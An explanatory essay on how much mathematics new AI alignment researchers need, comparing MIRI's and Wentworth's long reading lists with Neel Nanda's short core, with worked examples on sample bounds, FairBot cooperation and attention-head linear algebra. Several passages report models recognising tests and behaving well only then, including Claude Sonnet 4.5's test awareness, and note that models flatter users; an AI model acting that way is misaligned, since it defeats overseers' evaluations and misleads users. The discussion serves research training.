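# How much mathematics aspiring alignment researchers need

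## The question and the mathematics it concerns

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and on checking that they do. Part of it is pen-and-paper mathematics and philosophy, but most jobs involve experiments on neural networks, and the daily work is writing code, training models, testing them and studying their internals.

Established researchers give very different answers about how much mathematics people need before entering alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the independent researcher John Wentworth have published study guides that would take years of wide reading to complete. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of neural networks, recommends learning a small core of mathematics and then running experiments. The choice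 matters because a year spent on topology takes time away from learning practical skills such as debugging a training run.

### The kinds of work

Two career guides set out the division of labour: Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) and *AI safety technical research* (2023), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. They agree closely, but 80,000 Hours thanks Rogers-Smith for his help and his article, so their agreement is little more evidence than one guide alone would be.

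Both separate theory from experiment, and the people who choose and lead projects from the people who carry them out. Few jobs exist for carrying out theoretical projects. In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of only one employer that offered them, the Alignment Research Center. That leaves three common kinds of work: leading theoretical projects, leading experimental projects, and carrying out experimental projects.

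| Work | What it consists of | Mathematics | Rough test of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proving theorems, building formal frameworks, reasoning about future systems | Very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science | Could have entered a top PhD programme in either subject |
| Leading experiments | Choosing questions, proposing and directing projects | The basics, plus more theoretical understanding than contributors need | Publications good enough for a top-20 PhD programme in machine learning |
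| Contributing to experiments | Writing and running the code, often on other people's projects | Basic linear algebra, calculus and probability | Can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours |

The guides give mathematics a low priority for experimental work. 80,000 Hours calls it "much less important than programming and basic, practical ML" (machine learning). One reason, according to Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, is that software now does the multivariable calculus that people once had to know well to train a network. The software uses automatic differentiation to compute how the network's error changes with each of its parameters. Mukobi thinks many engineers can stop after the first few sections of each mathematics course.

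The guides cover theory in less detail, and Rogers-Smith says he does not know much about it. He usefully distinguishes mathematical work, whose output is a theorem, a counterexample or a new framework, from conceptual work, which is closer to philosophy and uses mathematics to tell whether a problem has been solved. One of his examples of mathematical work is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it has to infer. Would-be theorists are the readers who most need to know how much mathematics to learn, but the guides offer them little beyond the question "could you have got into a top PhD programme?"

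This advice dates from 2022 and 2023, and 80,000 Hours had barely changed its text by August 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists introductory courses in alignment, deep learning and ML engineering (writing, running and debugging the code that trains and tests models), but none in mathematics. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. The gaps they complained of did not include mathematics; they were in engineering, communication and, above all, research taste, the ability to pick good questions and predict which approaches will work. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can found a new line of research to become more valuable within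 two years, as AI takes over routine execution. That forecast comes from a small set of interviews, and MATS Research had not formally checked how its 2024 report held up.

### Five subjects

Linear algebra is the study of vectors, which here are lists of numbers, and the matrices that transform them. A neural network stores its intermediate results as vectors of "activations", often thousands of numbers long, and computes each layer from the previous one largely by multiplying by matrices of learned weights. Researchers can use linear algebra to investigate whether a network internally represents something its output doesn't reveal, for instance that the statement it is producing is false. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain direction, given by a vector v of length 1, represents falsehood. The dot product a·v measures how much of that direction is present in an activation vector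 a. The researcher can remove it by replacing a with a − (a·v)v, then check whether the output changes. Calculations like this are routine in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs.

Probability is the mathematics of belief under uncertainty. Suppose an overseer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having bad aims. The overseer also thinks that a bad model would misbehave in one test out of five, independently each time, and that a good model never would. After ten clean tests, the overseer should lower the 10% to about 1.2%. But if a bad model recognises every test and behaves well in it, a clean result is equally likely from a good or bad model, and the overseer's estimate should still be 10% after a thousand clean tests.

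The logic relevant to alignment concerns what a formal system can prove, including what a program can prove about another program or about itself. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that both will cooperate, given enough time to search, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can follow that reasoning, so it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. The theorem also implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which is a difficulty for a program deciding whether to trust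 a successor that reasons as it does. Such questions belong to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

Category theory describes structures by the maps between them and by how those maps compose. In alignment, it bears on the question of when an account of a system's parts adds up to an account of the whole. *Backprop as Functor*, by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras, gives an example. If two components that each learn by gradient descent are chained together, and each passes the right correction back to the one before, the result is the same learner as if the two functions had been joined first and trained as one. It is unclear whether this helps make AI systems safe. In a forum thread, *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a master's student in category theory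 who had tried to connect the subject to AI safety reported little success, and recommended this paper while doubting the case for its relevance to safety. That is one person's experience, but of the five subjects, category theory has produced the least for alignment so far.

Learning theory gives conditions under which a system trained on finite data will do well on new data. The corresponding question in alignment is whether good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations. In this area, researchers can measure the gap between theorem and practice.

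### A worked example

Start with a learner that picks one rule, or "hypothesis", from a finite set H, and that always picks one that makes no mistakes on its training examples. How many examples, m, does it take before such a rule can be trusted on new cases? Let ε be the error rate one is willing to accept and δ the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. The standard answer, which *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) has in this form, is

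m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The proof takes a few lines, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it in full. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets any one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets through m independent examples unscathed with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Require this to be no more than δ, solve for m, and the bound follows. It rests on two assumptions: some hypothesis in H is right about everything, and new cases come from the same source as the training examples.

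Let H be the set of all rules that fit into 20 bits, so |H| = 2^20, or about a million. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound comes to 370 examples. This is small for a million hypotheses because the bound grows with the logarithm of |H|. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only about 14 examples.

A network with 25 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, takes 800 million bits to write down. Each setting of those bits is one hypothesis, so the number of hypotheses, |H|, is 2^800,000,000. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the general form of this count. At 14 examples per bit, the bound is about 11 billion examples.

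Networks of about this size do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained one called Inception v3, which put 77.84% of unseen images into the right one of 1,000 classes. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.22 to match its error rate lowers the requirement only to 2.5 billion images, still some two thousand times what the network had. Dropping the assumption of a perfect fit doesn't help, because the bound then requires even more images. If we instead fix m at 1.28 million and solve for the error, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 433. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because even a network that got everything wrong would have an error rate of 1.

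Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network on shuffled labels that had nothing to do with the pictures. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, it learned 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on new images, which is chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 99.53% in training and 59.80% on new images. Both runs have the same H and the same number of examples, so any bound that depends only on those two quantities is the same for both.

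One reaction is to want better theory. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) is among the attempts that start from this mismatch, and so is singular learning theory, which deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the mathematics has been available for decades. Instead of counting every hypothesis equally, one assigns each a weight before seeing the data, with more weight for simpler ones. The cost of a hypothesis then depends on how far it can be compressed, however many rivals it has:

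true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where C is, give or take a small correction, the length in bits of the compressed network. Wilson reports that bounds of this family give non-vacuous guarantees even for models with billions of parameters. "Non-vacuous" is a modest word, however. For the ImageNet example, a guarantee that true error lies within 50 percentage points of training error would require squeezing a 100-megabyte network into about 115 kilobytes.

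An experimenter can measure the error directly by holding back 50,000 images, training on the rest, and testing the finished network on the held-back images. Because the network no longer changes in response to those images, the term for the size of H disappears, and with 99% confidence the measured error is within 0.7 percentage points of the true one. This takes a few lines of code and an inequality from a first course in probability. Someone who has done it a few times understandably loses patience with bounds in the billions.

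The measurement guarantees nothing about cases of a different kind. Like both formulas, it assumes that future cases resemble the sample, and a model that can recognise a test breaks that assumption. Zhao lists such a change in the data, called distribution shift, among the things that worst-case bounds leave out. A theorist can fairly object that the experiment does not cover the case alignment researchers worry about most, though the classical theorems do not cover it either.

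### Three depths

"You should know learning theory" can mean very different amounts of work. It may mean only knowing that sample bounds exist, roughly what goes into them, and that the simple ones are vacuous for large networks. A researcher can learn this in an afternoon, and it helps them recognise when to look something up or ask a specialist.

Using the tool fluently requires much more. Someone at this depth can derive the 370, notice that Inception v3 did not fit its training data perfectly, use the version of the bound that allows for this, and see what goes wrong when test cases and real ones differ. Gergely and Kōshin designed a course for alignment in spring 2025 that aimed to teach at this depth. It took four hours a week for six weeks, about half of that on problem sets, and covered an early part of the subject. They did not require advanced branches of mathematics, but they expected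 the dexterity people acquire over a mathematics degree, so students needed several years of practice before the 24 hours of the course.

Theorists need to be able to prove new results. One such result replaced a raw count of hypotheses with a weighting by simplicity, and anyone who wants to take the next step has to know why the existing proofs work and where their bounds are looser than necessary. Few people need that depth in more than one subject, and many don't need it in any. An interpretability researcher may use linear algebra fluently every day, know Löb's theorem only by name, and never prove a theorem.

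## The case for learning a lot of mathematics

The researchers who recommend years of mathematics mostly do theory, and they believe that nobody yet has the right concepts for alignment. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand because load and stress have exact definitions, but no comparable definition exists for a program's goals or for the conditions under which one program should trust another. A newcomer can't tell which branch of mathematics will supply the missing ideas, so it helps to know many. In the comments on Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021), a student asked what the mathematics of agency was like, and another commenter replied that it was "not even an identifiable field yet".

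Someone could agree that the concepts are missing and still expect to find them by experimenting on neural networks rather than by doing mathematics. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares grants that theoretical understanding often comes after practical application, but he considers it imprudent to rely on that order when the system might become superintelligent. Theorists who accept his argument still disagree about what to study.

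### MIRI's reading list

Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, first published the guide in 2014. It begins with set theory, the common language of modern mathematics. The reader then studies the first 18 chapters of George Boolos and colleagues' *Computability and Logic*, the first four chapters of E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, and the first five of a textbook on inference with probabilistic models. After that, the reader picks one research topic and studies it in depth.

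One of those topics, logical uncertainty, shows why the basics include both logic and probability. A person might know exactly how a complicated machine with two exits works and still not have time to work out which exit a ball dropped into it will take. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Among the other topics, decision theory also requires game theory and at least five chapters on provability logic, while Soares thought a paper or two would be enough for corrigibility, the study of systems that accept correction.

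Soares's guide lists linear algebra, topology and category theory near the end, under "Other Tools", which he considers useful for new research but unnecessary for understanding MIRI's. Set theory is among the basics, but in a 2013 review of a set theory textbook he guessed that logic and provability mattered more. He also asks readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", but to skip what they know, drop textbooks they dislike and change topics if one bores them. Someone who follows this advice would read far fewer books than the guide lists.

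The 2014 version listed no textbook on machine learning or AI among the basics. When a reader objected, Soares compared MIRI's work to Claude Shannon's in 1950. Shannon specified a procedure for playing perfect chess that no real computer could run, before anyone had a program that played well. Soares thought alignment was at the same stage and still needed a definition of success. Later versions added statistics, machine learning and AI, and in 2016 MIRI took up a second research agenda focused on machine learning.

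By March 2019, MIRI was encouraging programmers to apply for engineering jobs even if they knew nothing about its research. In June 2022, it added that it was hiring less and had stopped running its workshops. It also referred readers to outside advice, including Wentworth's on independent research. The guide had changed little since 2015. It is still a usable introduction to agent foundations, but it no longer describes a route to a job at MIRI.

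The 2019 note also includes advice from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher. In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant (2018) gives two answers to people who ask what to learn for agent foundations. One is to take the introductory class in every subfield, since he found later classes much less helpful. The other is to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems.

A fixed point of a function f is an input x that the function leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. If someone lays a map of a city on the ground in that city, one point on the map lies exactly over the place it represents. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so every player can respond again without changing strategy. Garrabrant considers his two answers nearly the same because fixed-point theorems turn up across mathematics. They matter for agents because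 an agent reasoning about others who are reasoning about it needs beliefs that stay correct once everyone acts on them.

### Two FairBots

Two programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other show how much logic this work takes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, calls each program FairBot and sets out the theorem, proved by Barász and colleagues, that the two cooperate. They play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect against an equivalent program with different spacing. FairBot avoids this by searching Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system, for proofs about the other program's behaviour.

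Let □P be the arithmetical sentence "PA has a proof of P", let A be "the first FairBot cooperates", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the programs' code, PA can prove that A holds exactly when □B does, and that B holds exactly when □A does.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. By step 1, □B gives A and □A gives B. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
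4. That is the premise Löb's theorem needs, with "A and B" as P, so PA proves that both cooperate.
5. Each program searches through all proofs, finds the one it needs, and cooperates.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4, and the proof of Löb's theorem depends on a fixed point. Suppose PA proves "□P implies P". We want to show that PA also proves P. A standard construction gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L implies P". PA can show that if L is provable, then so is "□L implies P", and so is □L, since PA can verify its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P, so PA proves "□L implies □P". By assumption, PA also proves "□P implies P", so it proves "□L implies P". This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It therefore proves □L as well, and P follows.

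To follow all of this, a reader needs:

- the logic of "and" and "if … then", and an idea of what a formal proof in PA is;
- the distinction between "PA proves P", a claim about PA, and □P, a sentence within PA;
- Gödel coding, which represents proofs as numbers so that arithmetic can describe them;
- the way PA expresses and proves facts about what programs do;
- three rules for □: if PA proves P, it proves □P; □(P implies Q) and □P together imply □Q; and □P implies □□P;
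- the diagonal lemma, which supplies the sentence L.

Anyone who accepts Löb's theorem without proof doesn't need the diagonal lemma or the third rule for □. The 18 chapters of *Computability and Logic* cover the whole list and end with the unprovability of consistency, a close relative of Löb's theorem. The argument uses no probability, topology or category theory. A good student could learn to check it in a term, but finding it took a much better feel for the subject.

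FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will, so it can't be exploited as long as PA proves only true things about what programs do. But its search has no time limit. Andrew Critch showed that a version that checks only proofs up to length k also cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough. Nobody has worked out how large k must be for a specific proof system, and Levine offers the question to newcomers as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation in the proof assistant Lean, using software that writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

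Real AI systems don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so these results may not apply to them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a MIRI researcher's reply that the systems in question need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. Proof is the easiest kind of reasoning to analyse exactly, and the hope is that some of the results still hold when the reasoner has limited time or is unsure. Critch's version of one result does hold, at least when time is limited.

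### Wentworth's wider curriculum

Wentworth recommends far more subjects than Soares and less depth in most of them. He argues that study has diminishing returns, since a first course introduces a subject's questions and tools and later courses add less. He also reasons that if the tools people already use on a problem were enough, somebody would probably have solved it, so the useful tool is likely to come from another subject.

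He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. For agency, he proposes asking how to use a complete description of an *E. coli* bacterium's chemistry to calculate what it believes and wants. His other rule is to "be able to model anything". If a student couldn't describe some system mathematically even in principle, and another field has good tools for it, the student should learn that field. The curriculum therefore includes mechanics, economics, control theory, chaos, statistical mechanics and a good deal of biology, because evolved organisms are among the few agents available for study.

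Two of Wentworth's strongest recommendations are Stephen Boyd's lectures on convex optimisation, which deals with problems where any locally best solution is also the best overall, and Jaynes's book on probability, at least chapters 1 to 4 and 20. Soares also assigns the first four chapters. The two disagree about pure mathematics. Wentworth thinks theorists must be comfortable writing proofs. Students often learn to write them in the core analysis course, which he considers otherwise mostly useless in practice. In the comments, he also advises skipping introductory courses in abstract algebra and topology, because later classes review the useful parts as needed. One reader disagreed about algebra, which had taught them to see symmetry as whatever stays the same under a set of operations.

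Wentworth's own study was deeper than "breadth over depth" may suggest. He read three textbooks and took two courses on linear algebra alone, then took two more courses on linear systems. He estimates that learning most of the material took him five or six years, starting from high school, and doubts that better planning could save more than a year or two unless somebody writes better study materials. When a reader suggested that independent study could be twice as fast as college, he found this plausible for some people. He says that nobody needs all of the material, and that the advice is not for students already struggling with a normal course load.

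In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) later set a higher standard. He wrote that making progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", regardless of degree; he has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

Wentworth's explanation is that most newcomers see no way into the hard problems and turn to easier ones. He imagines Alice, who spends months on how to make an AI report what it knows, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces results, and keeps his funding, so over time the field fills with people like him. In Wentworth's experience, physicists more often see a way in, and so did many of the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

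The evidence for this is mostly his own impressions. One reviewer of the post wrote that he had got facts wrong about the technical background of MATS researchers and was largely complaining that other people's taste differed from his. People who become physics postdocs were unusually able before they began, so their success wouldn't show how much the years of study contributed. Four years after the study guide appeared, one reader reported having studied much of what was on it and enjoyed the results, but still didn't know whether it would help to improve the world.

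### The dispute over category theory

People who agree that alignment needs new concepts disagree about category theory. Soares recommends it because it helps people notice patterns shared by distant branches of mathematics, which makes it easier to use tools from one branch in another. Another MIRI researcher valued it for reductionism, because explaining a mind by its parts means looking at the same thing on several levels at once, and category theory is good at relating levels. The researcher's conclusion was to learn every field of mathematics, so on this view category theory is part of learning mathematics broadly.

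In May 2021, MIRI researchers and the Topos Institute, which develops applications of category theory, brought their communities together for six days of online meetings (Hirsh, *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*). The organisers hoped category theory could make sense of ideas such as agency and control, which nobody had yet defined well.

The most concrete result that Hirsh describes is Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes. One can identify the outcome by asking how each coin landed, or by asking how the first landed and whether the two match. The usual mathematics of cause and effect starts after somebody has chosen the questions, or "variables", whereas Garrabrant's treats that choice as part of the problem and still recovers much of the older theory. Category theory offers a neat way to describe the construction, but a reader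 needs only finite sets to understand it.

The conversations went less well. When safety researchers said they wanted to control AI, a category theorist might ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, a category theorist who sympathized with his colleagues, admitted that in most of the conversations he witnessed, he did not hear them go from asking such questions to offering tools. He defended the questions by pointing to Russell's paradox, which mathematicians escaped by giving up the assumption that any description defines a set. He also proposed another summit to test whether any of the abstractions were good for the job.

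Wentworth spoke at the summit, and in the study guide he published later that year he warns students against areas that advertise extreme generality but are rarely useful. He says a lot of high-level mathematics is like this, without naming category theory. A fair test for students is whether category theory helps with one of the hard problems on his list. If it does, it is worth more time. The reader who came back after four years named it as the one very useful thing missing from the guide, so it does pass the test for some people. Even so, it is a poor first subject for someone entering alignment, because the theorists' results so far rarely depend on it.

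### Are these the right problems?

A more basic criticism than the length of the reading lists is that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or intractable. One commenter made it in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a discussion thread about mathematicians who fear for their jobs as AI proves major theorems. The commenter argued that programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove little about them in general, and that some questions concern things that don't exist, such as what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A working mathematician in the thread agreed.

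Soares's guide partly supports this. He asks how to find the best action for an agent that is a fixed program inside a larger fixed program. The agent will produce only one output, so asking what "would happen" if it produced another has no clear meaning. Soares wants to work on the problem because an agent cannot weigh its options without some answer to that question. The critic agrees that progress is possible, but only when the problem has enough structure and stays relevant to AI once made precise.

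FairBot meets the first condition. If two programs act only on what they can prove about each other, a general method can work out what they will do. The time this takes grows with the square of the problem's size. It is much less clear whether FairBot meets the second condition, since no AI system in use makes decisions based on such proofs.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues against proof-based alignment research on historical grounds. Deep learning progressed through experiments, often with crude tricks, rather than through theory, so the paper expects that alignment probably will too. Theorists can accept this history and still worry, as Soares put it, about relying on trial and error with a system that may be too powerful to correct afterwards. How much mathematics a person should learn depends heavily on how likely they think such a system is.

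Another commenter in the 2026 thread recalled that MIRI had "mostly" given up on completing its technical agenda in time. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that any serious approach to alignment still depends on the broad goals of agent foundations, and that people had wrongly taken MIRI's defeat as proof that all such work was doomed. This is a reasonable defence of working on those problems, but it supports the longest study plans less well. If MIRI stopped because time was short, someone who plans to study for six years before starting has the same difficulty.

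Another critic in the thread enjoys mathematics and thinks it teaches useful habits of mind, but wouldn't spend most of a researcher's training time on it. This person argued that mathematics has so far mostly helped companies make AI more capable, without making it easier to control. Someone else replied that mathematical skill matters most because controlling advanced AI will require a mathematical theory of mind, but neither offered evidence that would settle the disagreement.

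The theorists' advice is less extreme than their reading lists. Wentworth wants students to build machine-learning systems from scratch, because he regards current models as data about agency. He also wants them to practise explaining technical ideas in writing. The MIRI researcher who recommended learning every field of mathematics had read almost none of the books on MIRI's list. That researcher also advised people to talk to somebody at MIRI before spending two years on the mathematics in the hope of a job there.

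## The case for a small core and early experiments

In a guide last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda advises newcomers to mechanistic interpretability to spend a month on the basics rather than several years, then start doing research and fill gaps in their knowledge as they find them. His reason is that interpretability is an empirical science. Someone with a small language model can change an activation and often see within minutes whether their guess was right, so they learn faster by experimenting than by studying first. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

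### What he asks people to learn

The mathematics list is short:

- Linear algebra is essential. Nanda wants people to think fluently in vectors and matrices, and considers this by far the most valuable general mathematics for interpretability or machine-learning research.
- Basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus help, especially the parts that come up in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.
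- Other areas of mathematics are generally not worth learning, except for fun.

Set theory, provability logic, topology and category theory all fall under the last point.

He asks for more engineering, and assumes learners already know basic Python and some machine learning. He recommends that they code a simple transformer from scratch using chapter 1.1 of ARENA, a curriculum of coding exercises for alignment research. They should then do the first three sections of chapter 1.2, on interpretability tools, and preferably chapter 1.4.1, on causal experiments. He says they also need to rent computing power and get comfortable with at least one interpretability library.

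Nanda considers four techniques essential, and wants people to be able to code each of them on a small model:

- activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes;
- linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations;
- sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary (using one is enough, without training it);
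- finding the texts that most strongly activate some part of the network.

One of his exercises shows how little mathematics a first experiment needs. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and subtracts the average "sad" activation from the average "happy" one. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make its text happier. Most of the difficulty is practical. The first token of a prompt has odd activations, which the learner should leave out, and the result depends heavily on how large a multiple of the vector they add.

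The basics should take at most a month, or about 200 working hours. For the next two to four weeks, the learner does throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as replicating a published result and extending it a little. The learner then works in sprints of one or two weeks, and should drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going very well.

This order follows from how quickly people get feedback on each skill. They find out in minutes or hours whether their code works, but only after months whether they chose a good research question. Nanda therefore tells beginners to ignore research taste at first and take their questions from papers or mentors.

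Nanda's 2025 mathematics list differs little from the one he and Smith gave earlier in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*. The earlier list also puts linear algebra first and includes basic probability, gradients and the chain rule. It is more specific about probability, naming the central limit theorem and log likelihood, but leaves out information theory and optimisation. For linear algebra, it offers a choice between a video series and a textbook, whereas the 2025 guide recommends only the videos. Singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, was a "bonus" in the earlier list, but by 2025 Nanda wanted learners to make sure they understood it and why it works.

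### What fluency in linear algebra means

A single component of GPT-2 Small illustrates what he is asking for. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each. According to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, the components that move information from one token's vector to another's. Internally, each head works with only 64 numbers.

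Suppose an attention head attends to a token whose vector is x. Two matrices determine what the head copies. The value matrix W_V, with 64 rows and 768 columns, turns x into 64 numbers. The output matrix W_O, with 768 rows and 64 columns, turns those into a vector of 768 numbers, which the head adds to the destination token's vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiply the two matrices into one, M = W_O W_V. Leaving aside constant terms and the rescaling of x beforehand, the head adds Mx, scaled by how strongly it attends.

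M is 768 by 768, but every output is a combination of the 64 columns of W_O. The number of independent directions in a matrix's outputs is called its rank, so M has rank at most 64.

The same bottleneck limits what the head can pick up. Suppose n is a vector for which W_V n = 0. Then

M(x + n) = Mx + W_O(W_V n) = Mx

so adding n to the token's vector makes no difference to what the head copies. The condition W_V n = 0 amounts to 64 equations in 768 unknowns. Each equation removes at most one dimension from the set of solutions, which leaves at least 768 − 64 = 704. The head therefore ignores at least 704 independent directions, over nine-tenths of the space. (Other matrices determine where the head attends, and a change along one of these directions may still affect that.)

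If a researcher thinks a certain direction represents falsehood, they can multiply it by W_V. If the result is zero, this head can't copy that information to another token, however strongly it attends.

The singular value decomposition shows what the head does with the remaining directions. It writes the output as a sum of at most 64 terms:

Mx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + σ₆₄(v₆₄·x)u₆₄

In each term, the head takes the dot product of x with an input direction v, multiplies it by a number σ (the singular value), and writes the result along an output direction u. The input directions are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

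This is easy to check by hand with a toy head that works on vectors of three numbers and has only one internal number. Let W_V be the row (3, 4, 0) and W_O the column (0, 0, 2). For x = (1, 1, 1), the internal number is 3 + 4 = 7 and the output is (0, 0, 14). The decomposition has one term, with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), σ = 10 and u = (0, 0, 1). It gives the same output, because v·x = 1.4 and 10 × 1.4 = 14. The vector (5, −2, 1) also gives (0, 0, 14), since it differs from x only by (4, −3, 0), which the head maps to zero.

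All of this needs only multiplication, dot products and counting equations, not real analysis or abstract algebra. A standard library computes the decomposition in one line of code. Proving that every matrix has such a decomposition uses a result from outside this list, such as the fact that a continuous function on a sphere reaches a maximum, but a learner can take that result on trust.

Fluency also includes knowing how the decomposition can mislead. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for the singular directions that GPT-2 Small needs for particular tasks. In one task, the model must continue "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the right name. Keeping about 9% of the directions lowered its accuracy only from 79% to 70%. In one head, a single direction separated names from actions, and another picked out the first token of the text.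 The selected directions reproduced the model's behaviour much better than those with the largest singular values. A direction with a large singular value has a large effect on vectors in general, but it may have little to do with the task.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful units. The method always returns perpendicular directions, even if the model's concepts aren't perpendicular. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition isn't unique, because rotating the two pairs of directions together gives another valid one. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when the singular directions of the matrix that determines where a head attends do match the model's concepts. They found that the two usually lined up in small models where both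 could be observed, and proved that this must happen under certain conditions. Someone can apply their result with the linear algebra above, but proving it takes a deeper knowledge of linear algebra and some optimisation theory.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda now recommends less research of this kind. By September 2025, he considered tracing a task through a model's attention heads one of the field's past fads. Heads often have no single clear meaning, and researchers who found the heads responsible for a task rarely knew what to do next. He still thinks the techniques are worth learning.

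*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which his team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, explains the wider change. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chooses problems that matter for safety, with a measurable task to track progress. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

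Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector representing awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

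The mathematics again consists of subtracting one vector from another. Showing that the model behaved differently because it no longer recognised the test, and not because the added vector had damaged it in some other way, is harder. That takes careful experimental design, and more linear algebra wouldn't help much. The skills that Google DeepMind's team expects to carry over to its new work include manipulating a model's internals and testing rival explanations of its behaviour. The pragmatic turn therefore strengthens Nanda's case for a small core, at least for people who share his goals.

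### Language models as tutors

A short list is easier to recommend when learners can always get help with everything else. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thought the models were poor at expert work but good at the level of a junior researcher, which is what a beginner needs. He expected his detailed advice about them to go out of date quickly, and they have improved a great deal since.

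Nanda's main complaint is that people use the models too passively. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper can easily read the summary and agree with it without noticing that they haven't understood the paper. He suggests asking for exercises instead, or explaining the paper to the model in one's own words and asking what is wrong or missing. For linear algebra, he recommends giving the model the paper by Elhage and colleagues and having it write questions about the inside of a transformer.

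A good exercise of this kind is to work out when a later attention head can copy nothing that an earlier head wrote. This happens when the product of the later head's W_V and the earlier head's W_O, a 64 by 64 matrix, is zero, because the later head's value matrix then sends every output of the earlier head to zero. Solving this shows more understanding than reciting the definition of rank.

Models also tend to flatter, so Nanda suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's, for example by telling the model that a friend wrote it and will be hurt by anything less than brutal honesty. For facts the learner can't check, he recommends asking several models and comparing their answers.

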